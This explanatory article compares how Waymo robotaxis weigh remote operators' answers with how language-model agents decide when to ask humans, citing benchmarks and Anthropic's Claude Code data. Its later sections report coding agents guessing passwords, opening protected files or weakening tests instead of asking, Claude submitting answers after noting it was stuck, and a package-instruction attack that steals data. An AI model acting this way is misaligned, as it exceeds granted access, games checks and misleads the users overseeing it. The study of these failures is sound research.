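Waymo's cars had also passed school buses because of a software fault. The company explained in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), that a car waiting for a bus could misclassify itself as blocking the bus and drive on. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this fault and finished installing a correction on 17 November 2025. In January, by contrast, the car stopped and did not move until it received the agent's answer.

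Most of the known violations happened after the correction, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a review on 9 November 2026 to find out why. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Nobody has yet made public how many of the later violations involved a wrong answer, but the review may show this.

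The question in Austin was also badly worded because it combined two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was one with its signals off. The remotely driven robot's question, "Can I drive through?", had a similar problem.

### Do the vehicles reject bad advice?

All seven companies that replied to Senator Edward J. Markey claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Aurora wrote that its trucks follow a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. May Mobility wrote that its software can reject, adjust or delay what an operator proposes. Waymo described a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. Markey's office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on these assurances.

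The assurances may hold when an operator suggests a path but not when the operator supplies a fact. The car can compare a suggested path with the obstacles its sensors detect, and reject one that would hit a cyclist. The agent in Austin instead told the car that the signals were off. If they had been, driving past the bus would have been legal, so a safety check that accepted the agent's answer would have found nothing wrong with the manoeuvre.

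This explanation is an inference, since neither Waymo nor the NTSB has published how the car combined the answer with its own estimate. If the inference is correct, the companies' assurances cover only some of the ways an operator can cause harm.

The senator's staff also suggest that the agent may have had no American driving licence, or may have received outdated images over a slow connection. Both look unlikely. The licensing gap they found at Waymo concerns its overseas staff, and this agent was in Michigan. The network delay from Waymo's American centres is usually short, and the stop arms were still out when the car drove past. Their remaining question is why the car followed the advice, and it matters most for the design.

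### Obeying an answer or weighing it

A designer can have the car treat an operator's answer as a command, which replaces the car's own belief. The car can instead treat the answer as evidence and combine it with its own belief, weighting each by its reliability.

These numbers are illustrative and don't describe Waymo's cars or staff. Suppose a car asks operators about 1,000 buses. For each bus it estimates a 90 per cent chance that the signals are active, and they are active on about 900 of them. Suppose also that operators answer wrongly 5 per cent of the time, whether the signals are on or off.

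| | Operator answers "Yes" | Operator answers "No" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals active | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Signals off | 5 | 95 | 100 |

Operators answer "No" 140 times, but the bus's signals are active in 45 of those cases (32 per cent). A car that follows these answers will pass the bus in all 45 cases.

Bayes' rule, written in odds, gives the same result. The car starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the signals are active. If operators err at a rate *e* whether or not the signals are active, a "No" multiplies these odds by *e*/(1 − *e*), here 0.05/0.95. The new odds are about 0.47 to 1, a probability of about 32 per cent. The next table gives this probability for other starting beliefs and error rates.

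| Car's belief before asking | Operators err 1% of the time | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 90% | 8% | 32% | 69% |
| 99% | 50% | 84% | 96% |

Whether the car should then drive on depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose passing an active bus is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly for an inactive one. The car should go only if the chance that the signals are active is below about 1 per cent. If operators err 5 per cent of the time, a single "No" brings the chance that low only if the car's estimate was below about 16 per cent before the operator answered.

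At 90 per cent, the car should therefore wait whatever the operator answers, so it has no reason to ask. Waiting usually does little harm here. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman argues that any need to move can wait until the bus has closed its door and turned its signals off. If the car keeps watching, it will probably see the stop arms fold back, which is better evidence than an operator's opinion.

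Weighing an operator's answer against the car's own belief protects against bad operators only if the car's confidence is accurate, and in an unknown situation it often isn't. At a blind spot, a car can be 99 per cent sure of something false. If an operator who errs 5 per cent of the time then gave it the correct answer, the car would still be 84 per cent sure of the false belief.

One compromise is for the agent to always obey an instruction to stop, but to weigh permission to go against its own assessment. An operator who can always stop the machine keeps control of it even when its confidence is misplaced. Competence-aware systems obey both kinds of answer. Stopping can still cause problems, as the cars at San Francisco's dark junctions showed.

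A company would also need the error rate for the kind of question the car is asking. Waymo's agents handle tasks that range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Their average error rate across all these tasks would probably understate how often they err on difficult traffic scenes, particularly if the cars ask mainly about scenes that are hard to interpret. The rule also assumes that the car and the operator make mistakes independently, but if glare hides the stop arm in the only camera image, the operator may repeat the car's error.

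The letters from Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Tesla give no error rates for their operators, so outsiders cannot do this calculation with real figures.

### Why operators make mistakes

A remote operator usually joins a scene already in progress. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, measured how quickly people can make sense of a traffic scene. They showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the cars on a plan of the road and estimate their relative speeds. Placement improved with clip length up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds.

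Operators also need time to take physical control. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, tested 26 drivers in a simulator where nothing urgent was happening. The drivers resumed control about 2 to 26 seconds after a request, and were slower if they had been reading.

These results matter most when the operator has to judge moving traffic, for instance before approving a path across a junction. They explain what happened in Austin less well, because the agent there had to recognise a stationary bus and its signals and did not have to take over the driving.

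Attention also declines during long periods of monitoring. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) had people monitor the road from a simulated self-driving car for 40 minutes. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly to those they did detect. This is a concern for autonomous systems that a person must supervise continuously. Remote-assistance operators instead answer separate requests, which may keep them more alert.

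The companies manage fatigue in different ways. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts. May Mobility's specialists work less than eight hours, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Tesla's specialists spend about seven and a half hours at their desks, with two 15-minute breaks and lunch. None of the three companies has published evidence on how its schedule affects mistakes.

An operator may also miss a signal because it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage X-rays. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7 per cent of the tools. When only 1 per cent did, they missed 30 per cent. If a car mostly asks about buses with their signals off, its operators may similarly get used to answering "No". Besides taking up the operators' time, needless questions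 could then make their answers to the important ones worse.

Operators can be too ready to agree with the machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category for about 80 per cent of the images when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

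Motional's cars send their operators a proposed plan to approve or replace, which invites the same kind of deference. An operator who approves a bad plan because the car proposed it adds no safety, but the car's records will still show a human approval. In Austin, the agent's answer led the car to do the opposite of what it had done, so deference is a less obvious explanation.

The operator's view is limited too. Motional's agents can use the car's exterior cameras and sensors but have no audio from the cabin. A person in the street could turn their head, listen or walk a few steps to look behind an obstacle. In Austin, a still image might have caught the buses' lights between flashes, though the extended stop arms should have been visible. Waymo has since worked with the school district to test how its cars perceive the buses' lighting patterns, according to School Bus Fleet.

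None of these experiments tested professional remote-assistance agents. The experiments identify likely causes of error, but their percentages can't replace the companies' missing figures.

### Asking better questions

The simplest remedy is to ask about one thing at a time and avoid a plain yes or no. The car could ask "What are the red lights and stop arms on this vehicle doing?" or offer separate choices for flashing lights, extended arms and "can't tell". The operator would then have to look for the stop arm before answering, and could choose "can't tell" instead of guessing. If two-thirds of the 45 wrong "No" answers in the illustration became "can't tell", and the correct answers did not change, the chance that the signals were active after a "No" would fall from 32 to 14 per cent.

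The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Studies have found that robots do better when they ask about a specific difficulty, but those studies mostly concerned household objects and spoken instructions. An open question also takes longer to answer, which matters when thousands of requests arrive at once.

The car could also show the agent its evidence, such as an outline around the object it has classified as a stop arm, or a replay of the last few seconds. This would help an agent who had overlooked the stop arm, but the mammography experiment suggests it would also mislead agents when the car was wrong.

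A possible solution is to have the operator answer before seeing the car's evidence. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this order and other ways of making people think before they accept a computer's advice. In an experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a company that chose its screens by staff preference might choose less effective ones.

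### A second operator

A car could ask another operator when the first answer contradicts its own belief. In the illustration, it would need a second opinion on only the 140 "No" answers out of 1,000. If the two operators err independently, both will say "No" for only about two of the 900 buses with active signals. The chance that the signals are active after two "No" answers falls sharply to 2.4 per cent, but this is still above the 1 per cent limit, so the car should wait.

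Operators who look at the same poor image won't err independently. Suppose each operator is wrong 5 per cent of the time overall, but the second is wrong half the time when the first is wrong. If both answer "No", there is still a chance of about 20 per cent that they are wrong. A different camera angle or a later image would make the second opinion more useful, and the second operator should not know the first one's answer.

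The extra opinion also takes staff time, which is scarcest during a surge. It makes sense for a question about a school bus and much less sense for one about a cone on an empty road.

### Rejecting answers that conflict with the sensors

The car could refuse to act on a "No" when its own evidence for active signals is strong. In the illustration, this rule would prevent 45 illegal passes. It would also reject 95 correct answers, making the car wait behind buses whose signals were off. That is about two needless waits for each illegal pass prevented, which is worthwhile for a school bus.

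Rejecting an operator's answer may not always be safe. If a car mistakes a picture of a bus on an advertisement for a real bus, it will reject any answer that tells it to move, and it may block the road until somebody comes to collect it. The threshold for rejecting an answer therefore has to depend on the harm at stake and on what the car will do next. After rejecting an answer, the car should seek a second opinion or take another route, so that it doesn't wait indefinitely because of its own mistake.

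Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the important question is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. A company could test this directly by giving simulated cars deliberately wrong answers and counting how many lead to a dangerous or illegal manoeuvre. The wrong answers would have to include false facts as well as unsafe paths.

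### Auditing answers before learning from them

An operator's wrong answer is more serious when it trains a fleet than when it affects only one car. If Motional's operators approved a bad plan and it went into the training data, other cars could learn to repeat it with more confidence and ask operators for help less often, and a competence-aware system has the same weakness.

Several companies review their operators' work. Tesla audits a selection of help requests and takes operators off active duty for coaching if it finds a gap in their knowledge. May Mobility looks for sessions that its staff could have handled better and recreates them in a simulator for training. These reviews aim to improve the operators, and neither company describes checking answers before they reach the machine.

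How reliable operators appear also depends on the measure used. Motional evaluates its agents partly on whether they complete a request and how long they take. By those measures alone, the answer in Austin might have counted as a success, since the car received a reply and drove on.

Auditors would find more mistakes by starting with the answers that contradicted the car. In the illustration, those 140 answers include 45 of the 50 wrong ones, while 140 answers picked at random would include about seven. Auditors could often use later footage to check whether an answer was right. If a stop arm folds back ten seconds after the agent's answer, it was almost certainly out when the agent replied.

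A company can't rely on outsiders to find the errors. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that the reports came mainly from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras, while Atlanta's depended on witnesses. Waymo found the first known case of the earlier software fault through its own monitoring, and that case had not led to a citation.

Auditing delays learning even when the operator was right. The 95 correct answers that contradicted the car are the most useful examples it could learn from, because they show where its perception is wrong. Until the audit is done, the cars may keep asking the same needless question. Discarding every conflicting answer unchecked would be worse, because the car would then learn only from operators who agreed with it.

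## Do language-model agents ask when they should?

A driverless car asks its operators about a fairly small set of situations, such as buses, obstacles and dark traffic signals. A *language-model agent*, which uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out through software, isn't limited to a small set. In one afternoon it might rename files, query a database and reply to a customer. Designers can't list its states in advance, so they can't write an autonomy profile for each one.

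The agent has an advantage over the robot at the closed door because it can describe its doubt in words. It can ask which of two customers called Smith the user means, or explain that two instructions conflict. A *coding agent*, which writes and runs programs, can also test part of its work before asking anyone. A *computer-use agent*, which reads screenshots and clicks on buttons, has less to check its work against. Lin and colleagues point out that it can misread the screen and then reason confidently from the mistake.

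Users can undo many software actions, but not all. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) notes that graphical programs often have an undo function and a confirmation box, while some typed commands delete files or a database table immediately. It also warns that an agent may require no more confidence to click "Confirm Delete" than to click "Next". In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of computer-use agents with blind users, participants wanted the agent to ask before it deleted content, modified files or changed settings.

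### Choosing when to ask

The simplest trigger is a confidence score. *VeriOS* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent called OS-Kairos that scores its confidence in every action and calls for a human when the score falls below a threshold. Another agent, GEM, calls for a human when a screen looks unlike its training data. Novelty is a poor guide to harm, because a confirmation box for deleting everything looks the same as thousands of other boxes.

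Wu and colleagues object that a bare confidence score gives the human no reason for the interruption and leaves them to operate the screen. They trained their own agent, VeriOS-Agent, to ask a question when it recognises one of four kinds of "untrustworthy" screen: faults such as pop-ups and lost connections, sensitive actions such as sharing a location, requests with information missing, and requests that several options would satisfy. They made two training examples from each screen. In the first, the model had to name the kind of screen and write a question. In the second, it received the question with a human's answer and had to choose the right action.

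The researchers collected 622 screenshots from phones, tablets, computers and websites, about 60 per cent of them untrustworthy. The table gives the percentage of steps on which each model chose the correct action. The last column is for the best overall of the 13 untrained models.

| Kind of screen | Qwen2.5-VL-32B, before training | The same model, after training | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
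| Several valid options | 10 | 45 | 17 |
| Missing information | 14 | 71 | 21 |
| Fault | 36 | 82 | 50 |
| Sensitive action | 78 | 93 | 78 |
| Normal | 61 | 70 | 72 |
| All screens | 45 | 69 | 54 |

Training helped most where the user's request was incomplete, and it did not make the model worse on normal screens. But the test was small. Judging from the percentages, it appears to have had 187 screens, only 14 of which had missing information, so 71 per cent would be ten screens. The human's answers were also written in advance. Wu and colleagues report an overall score of 74 per cent after further reinforcement learning, but the scores for each kind of screen imply about 70.

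The trained 32B model still misjudged the kind of screen a quarter of the time. Such an agent will sometimes interrupt the user over an ordinary screen and sometimes act when it should have asked.

Lin and colleagues describe a more principled rule. The agent chooses the question with the highest *expected information gain*, which is how much the answer will reduce uncertainty about what the user wants, on average. It asks the question only if that gain exceeds the burden of the interaction.

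Suppose a user writes "send the report to Alex", and there are two reports and two people called Alex. If all four combinations are equally likely, the uncertainty is 2 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Asking "Which Alex?" leaves two combinations, which removes 1 bit. Asking "Do you mean the final report, to Alex Chen?" removes both bits if the answer is "yes", but three times in four the answer is "no" and three combinations remain. That question removes 0.81 bits on average, so the agent should ask "Which Alex?".

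The number of bits an answer provides doesn't measure the harm a wrong guess would do. If the report is public, sending it to the wrong Alex does little damage, and asking which Alex the user meant may not be worth a minute of their time. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) therefore has the agent ask only when it expects the answer both to reduce uncertainty and to improve its next action. The rule can also undervalue a first question. As *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) notes, a question may be useful mainly because its answer makes a good second question possible.

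Telling a model to "ask when unsure" does not replace such a rule. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models given only a prompt either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Their remedy is to train models with two separate rewards, one for replies that make the correct answer more probable and one for asking only when a request is ambiguous.

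### How well confidence predicts failure

A confidence threshold works only if confidence is lower when the agent is about to fail. Lin and colleagues tested this in 2026 by having agents state, at every step, their probability of completing the task. They compared these probabilities with a crude predictor, the number of steps taken so far.

One task, HotpotQA, gives the agent up to six steps to answer a factual question that requires looking up several articles. The other, ALFWorld, gives it up to 50 steps to find and move objects in a text-based household simulation. The table shows the chance that a moment from a successful run gets a more favourable score than a moment from a failed one. A perfect predictor gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5.

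| Task and model | Runs that succeeded | Stated chance of success | Confidence in each step, multiplied | Step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 66% | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 51% | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

On HotpotQA, the agent's stated chance of success predicted the outcome slightly better than the step count did, but the difference could be due to chance. On ALFWorld, the step count was a far better predictor. Llama's score of 0.29 means it tended to state higher confidence in the runs that failed, so a designer deciding when the agent should ask would have done better to ignore its stated confidence.

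The step count predicts failure on ALFWorld because successful runs end early and failing ones continue to the step limit. It can therefore help detect that an agent is stuck, but it can't identify a dangerous action early in a run.

These are small models, and Lin and colleagues warn against applying the figures to other models. They repeated the HotpotQA test with a much stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered 72 per cent of the questions correctly. Its stated confidence separated good runs from bad ones better than the step count, which did no better than chance. But it was overconfident throughout, by about 25 percentage points in the early steps and 61 in the few runs that lasted longer.

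Every model Lin and colleagues tested became more overconfident as a run went on. In the last ten steps of ALFWorld, Llama's average stated chance of success was 83 percentage points higher than the share of those runs that succeeded. Averaging over a whole run can hide this pattern, because in some models low confidence at the start offsets high confidence at the end.

Designers often correct overconfidence by replacing each stated confidence value with the success rate they have observed for that value. For Llama, this reduced the average calibration error to nearly zero. But the corrected score was practically the same at every step, about 11 per cent, so it was useless for deciding when to ask.

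Errors also came early: in runs that contained a mistake, Qwen made its first one about a third of the way through and Llama about a fifth. At that step, both models stated an average confidence of about 85 per cent in their action, so asking for help only when confidence fell below, say, 70 per cent would usually have missed the mistake. Around 60 per cent of these runs later got back to a position as close to the goal as before the mistake, but only 8 to 10 per cent succeeded.

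The probabilities the model assigns to the words of its chosen action may be a better signal. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) used a second language model to label 2,411 ALFWorld steps as right or wrong. Uncertainty about the words of the action separated right steps from wrong ones with a score of 0.71, compared with 0.60 for uncertainty about the words of the preceding reasoning. These scores are for individual steps, not whole runs, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

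Piatrashyn and colleagues used this signal to pass difficult steps to a larger model rather than to a human. The smaller model alone succeeded in 68 per cent of runs. Passing on the steps it was uncertain about raised this to 81 per cent, about as good as using the larger model throughout. Passing on steps at random raised it to 77 per cent, so most of the improvement came from getting help at all, and choosing when to get it added about four points.

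### Tests with missing information

Ordinary benchmarks reveal little about whether agents ask when they should, because they give the agent everything it needs. Some even discourage questions. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) reproduces the instructions given to a GPT-5.4 agent on OSWorld, a widely used test of computer use. They include the line "You can act without asking for confirmation."

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built 300 tasks that an agent can't complete without asking. They took programming problems and database queries that leading models could usually solve, then removed or muddled three to five pieces of information in each. For example, a request might be for "quick pit stops" in a motor-racing database, with "quick" left undefined. The agent could question a simulated human, a language model that supplied the missing fact if the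 question was about it and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant.

The table counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

| Task and model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps resolved by asking | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database queries** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
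| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| **Programming** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% |

The fall in solved tasks exaggerates how badly agents ask, because an agent has to fill every gap to pass a task. An agent that resolved 80 per cent of the gaps would fill all four gaps in a typical task 41 per cent of the time. The share of gaps resolved by asking is a fairer measure, but it is still low. In programming, every model missed more than 60 per cent of the gaps.

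When the GPT models failed, they mostly proceeded on a wrong assumption without detecting that anything was missing. Claude often mentioned the problem in its reasoning. In 45 per cent of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment problems, it stated that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. Better detection of missing information would help agents that overlook the problem, but not agents that already recognise it and don't act on it.

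Asking every question at the start wouldn't work either. When Claude had only the written task and no access to the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61 to 11 per cent, because most gaps appear only during the work.

*LHAW* (2026) reports more favourable results. GPT-5.2 solved 91 per cent of incomplete programming tasks within three attempts when it could ask questions, 22 points more than when it could not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79 per cent and gained nothing from asking. The results probably differ between the benchmarks because an agent could often guess the missing information correctly in *LHAW*, whereas Trinh and colleagues rejected any gap that an agent could fill by searching or guessing. *LHAW* also shows that frequent questions bring diminishing returns. GPT-5.2 asked most often and gained most overall, but on two of the test sets it gained the least per question.

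Agents also stop asking too soon. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) tested models on problems in mathematics, logic, biology and medicine. The models usually detected that information was missing, but underestimated how much, and answered before they had enough.

An agent that doesn't ask may try to get around an obstacle instead. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested coding agents against deliberate barriers, such as missing access rights, and recorded 19,371 runs. In some of them, the agent tried to guess a password, open a protected file or weaken the tests its program had to pass. If the agent had asked, the user could have granted or refused access.

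Asking an agent whether to continue before an important step seems to help. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents on tasks where the evidence of harm appeared on one screen and the agent had to confirm the action on another. The researchers recreated the moment before confirmation and asked the agent whether it should submit or stop. This cut harmful confirmations by 5 to 12 percentage points and harmless completions by less than 3. When the evidence was on the confirmation page, the question cut harmful confirmations by 17 to 27 points. The agents could often recognise the harm when the evidence was in front of them, but did not carry that evidence from one screen to the next. A designer could send every "stop" answer to a human.

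Training can also improve how models ask. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a further reward for the share of gaps it found. After training, it asked better questions and solved more of the held-out tasks. A version trained only on database queries also asked better questions about programming, and vice versa. The HiL-Bench results date from April 2026, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, so newer models may do better.

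### Questions and approvals in daily use

The best data on real use come from Anthropic's study of its own products. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and about a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Claude classified the data, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the underlying conversations by hand.

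Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic gives these as the most common reasons why it stopped:

| Reason for stopping | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather test results or diagnostic information | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
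| To request passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

At most of these stops, the agent asks for information or a preference, which it then uses to decide for itself. Only the last row closely matches the verified autonomy of a competence-aware system. Anthropic takes the pattern as a sign that Claude has some measure of its own uncertainty, but concedes that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. Usage data also can't show the questions an agent should have asked but didn't, which HiL-Bench measures.

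Users changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default. New users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. At least the more attentive among them had moved from verified to supervised autonomy. We can't tell from these averages whether the people who approved everything were the same people who interrupted.

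Anthropic estimates that 0.8 per cent of the million actions it sampled, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This low share supports asking rarely, provided the agent can tell which actions are irreversible.

People approve 93 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic data cited by Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter. Most of the proposed actions may have deserved approval, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness.

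An experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 gives stronger evidence. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reports that 1,053 paid developers worked through a session in which one permission prompt had been replaced with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. People may take more care with their own computers than in a paid study, but there is no evidence that they would catch most such commands.

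These figures imply that an approval carries almost no information about whether a command is dangerous. If users refuse 7 per cent of ordinary prompts and 13.6 per cent of dangerous ones, they approve 93 and 86.4 per cent. If a command has a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, the user's approval lowers that chance only to 0.93 per cent. This calculation is rough because the two rates come from different groups of people, but a system that widened its own permissions based on such approvals would learn mainly that users approve most prompts.

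Anthropic responded by making Claude Code ask less often. Its "auto mode" lets Claude Code proceed by itself. InfoQ's *Inside Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026) describes how the mode still requires human approval at certain points for sensitive operations. Auto mode became the default for most subscribers on 14 August 2026. Anthropic reports that it would have blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment.

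This is a large improvement on 13.6 per cent, but a filter that blocked everything would score 100. The figure therefore means little without the share of harmless commands that auto mode also blocks. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but he wants independent confirmation and prefers to run agents where they can't reach anything valuable. He gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download a second package, which then steals data. Each command looks like routine setup, and he doubts any version of auto mode could catch the attack.

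### What happens to the answer

A competence-aware system stores each answer as a labelled example and recalculates its predictions. A language-model agent usually just adds the user's reply to its *context*, the text the model receives before it chooses its next action. The model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. When the session ends, or the context grows too long and the software cuts it, the answer is lost and the agent may ask the same question again.

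To prevent this, some developers have the agent write notes in a memory file, which the software adds to the context of later sessions. Suppose a user allows an agent to delete a folder called "build", and the agent writes "User permits deleting build folders". That folder held temporary files that a program could recreate, but a "build" folder in the next project might hold the only copy of a finished product. Because the agent left out the circumstances, it turned a single permission into a general rule. Lin and colleagues advise checking stored information before reusing it, since the agent may have made a mistake when writing it. A safer note would include the project, the date and the reason, and would still not count as permission for irreversible actions.

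There is little direct evidence on whether stored answers help with new tasks. The closest comes from Wu and colleagues, who added correct questions and answers to the prompts of four untrained models and tested them on normal screens that required no question. The smaller models got worse. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 38 to 30 per cent of steps correct, while the 32B version stayed at 61 per cent and the 72B version fell from 72 to 71. This wasn't a test of memory across tasks, but it suggests that even accurate notes can distract a weak model. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of incomplete programming requests, similarly warns that extra questions can fill the context with irrelevant material and cancel out the benefit of the useful answers.

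An agent can also learn from answers without changing the language model or keeping notes. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, add a separate program that estimates the chance that help would improve the agent's output. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the agent asks. If not, it still asks occasionally, perhaps 5 per cent of the time, to check whether it is missing useful help. Each of those occasional answers counts 20 times as much as an ordinary one, because it represents itself and 19 similar cases in which the agent didn't ask. The program uses the results to adjust the estimate and the threshold, to keep the share of missed opportunities below a limit the designers choose.

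Kiyani and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash on medical diagnosis, database queries, household planning and mathematics. The agent asked for help far less often than when the model decided for itself, and it missed a similar or smaller number of the cases where help would have mattered.

The program learns when help is useful but doesn't retain the help, so an agent may still ask for the same fact twice. The program also has to judge whether each answer improved the result, which in mathematics it can do by comparing the result with a known solution. Where none exists, Kiyani and colleagues suggest counting any change in the output as an improvement, provided the source of help is reliable. If a user approved or corrected things carelessly, the program would learn to ask more often for answers that make the work worse.
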